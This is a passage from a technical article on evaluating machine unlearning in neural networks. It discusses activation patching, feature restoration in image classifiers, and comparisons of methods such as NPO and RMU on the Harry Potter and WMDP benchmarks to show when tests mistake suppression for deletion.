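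A high score doesn't prove deletion either. An unlearning method could scramble the hidden states in one layer and leave a later layer to unscramble them. Patching would then show complete erasure at the scrambled layer, because the original model's layers can't decode those states, even though no information is missing. A fact may also return after retraining even if no hidden state expressed it beforehand. Because the score is capped at 1, a model whose hidden states are merely broken can get the same score as a retain-only model.

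### Restoring a suppressed class

An evaluator can restore only the parts of a hidden state associated with the forgotten information, instead of copying the whole state. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, did this for image classifiers using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose the 20 features that best identified the class "bird" in CIFAR-10. Deleting these features from the original classifier lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and barely affected other classes, so the features matter for recognizing birds.

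For each bird picture, they then took the value of each feature in the original model and in the unlearned one, and set the unlearned model's feature to

restored value = unlearned value + α × (original value − unlearned value).

The unlearned model's remaining layers processed the result. If the model now recognized birds, the researchers concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class. The table shows some of their 12 methods.

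| Method | Accuracy on birds after unlearning | After restoration at layer 8 | After restoration at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 63.3% | 96.3% |
| Retrained without birds | 0% | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 0.1% | 27.2% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row should make an evaluator cautious. The researchers had retrained that network on the other nine classes, starting from a model pretrained on a large image collection. Their conclusion that it inherited general features from pretraining is plausible, but retained knowledge can't easily explain why it assigned the label "bird" 99.4% of the time, because its output layer had never been trained on a picture with that label.

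The intervention itself may be responsible for the "bird" predictions. An α of 1 would restore each feature's original value, but Jang and colleagues set α to 10, which makes the change ten times as large. The added signal also comes from the original model, which can recognize birds. A strong enough signal could lower the scores of the nine other classes until "bird" has the highest score. Success therefore shows that the later layers respond to these features, but not that the unlearned network still computes them. A stronger test would use only features computed by the unlearned network and include a control network pretrained on data without birds.

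The failures are also hard to interpret. The CF-K network recognized 12.2% of birds without restoration but only 0.1% with restoration at layer 8, so the test can miss information that the ordinary output reveals. Jang and colleagues describe EU-K's result as effective deletion, but EU-K resets some layers to random values, and the new layers may not respond to the original network's features. Any layers it didn't reset could still detect birds. The researchers also warn that the features depend on the autoencoder's settings, and that autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

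### Running several tests on one model

Comparing several tests can expose some of their errors even when a model's contents are unknown. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this early on in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They studied a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter by replacing names and terms from the books with generic ones in the training text. Those researchers had measured success with a "Familiarity" score, for which GPT-4 looks for details specific to Harry Potter in the model's continuations of a text. The score had fallen by 77%.

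Familiarity stayed below the original model's in Spanish and Russian, after jailbreaks, and when the prompt included a summary of the books. But the unlearned model did almost as well as the original on trivia questions with two options, and slightly better when it had to write short answers. On the easier two-option questions, linear probes found the correct answer equally well in both models. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity favored the unlearning method, which had taught the model to avoid the words that raise the score.

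The study included no model that had never read about Harry Potter, so guessing may explain part of the two-option results. The short answers are better evidence because they are harder to guess.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in October 2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP's hazardous biology questions. NPO and RMU looked equally good on multiple-choice questions, where an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU. When the model had to write its answers, 2% contained the correct answer after NPO and 16% after RMU, compared with 70% for the original model.

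NPO's low score, which seems to favour it, is little evidence of what the model's weights contain, because a model that can't write coherent answers will fail any test of written knowledge. In one example, NPO's answer was a meaningless string repeated many times. With a larger Qwen model, NPO scored 0% on school mathematics problems, while RMU scored 90%.

Retraining also gave conflicting results. The table shows scores on the hazardous questions for the Qwen models.

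| Method | Before retraining | After training on hazardous text | After training on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| RMU | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.32 to 0.36 |

The unrelated tasks were mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence implies another. None of these could have taught the NPO model much about dangerous biology, so the rise in its score is good evidence that the knowledge had remained. The same test found almost nothing in the RMU model. Deeb and Roger measured a high recovery rate for RMU in a Llama model, so the test probably missed knowledge that was still there. Training on hazardous text raised both models' scores, but that text could have taught them the answers.

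Across the 12 methods, resistance to jailbreaks correlated more strongly with resistance to retraining on hazardous text than with resistance to unrelated training. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because jailbreaks and retraining on hazardous text both target the forgotten subject. If so, agreement between these two tests is weaker confirmation of removal than it looks, since both could miss the same knowledge.

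### From small models to pretraining

Most of these checks used small networks, or facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning. The resulting error rates may not hold for knowledge that a large model learned from many documents during pretraining. For example, Fan and colleagues found that quantizing an NPO model's weights to four bits raised its score on forgotten books from 2.1 to 30.3 in MUSE, where models first learn the text by fine-tuning. On WMDP, which tests knowledge from pretraining, NPO's score stayed at 28% after quantization. An evaluator who chose quantization because it worked on MUSE would have detected no remaining knowledge on WMDP.

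The same experiment shows that damage to a model can look like forgetting. Rounding lowered an RMU model's score on the forgotten books from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also lowered the score on material the model was supposed to keep, from 59.6 to 25.8.

Some findings seem to carry over to pretrained models. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) used activation patching and restored original weights in two seven-billion-parameter models, without first teaching them the facts to be forgotten. According to Lee, Kim and Jo, the results showed that unlearning had changed how strongly the final layers used the stored knowledge but had left the knowledge intact. This matches what gradient ascent did to the Boolean clauses and supports the view that checking outputs alone often misses retained knowledge, but it doesn't provide an error rate for any test on pretrained models.

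Measuring a test's error rate would require pretrained models with known contents. The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released are a possible start, although their filter may have let some hazardous text through. Training 30 models of each kind on 550 billion tokens would be very expensive. A cheaper design would count errors across facts instead of across models. A developer could invent several hundred people, put a randomly chosen half of their birth years into the pretraining data, and later check how often a test is wrong about each half. The developer could also apply an unlearning method to the included half, changing only later layers as Deeb and Roger did, to measure how often the test misses facts that the model still stores but no longer outputs.
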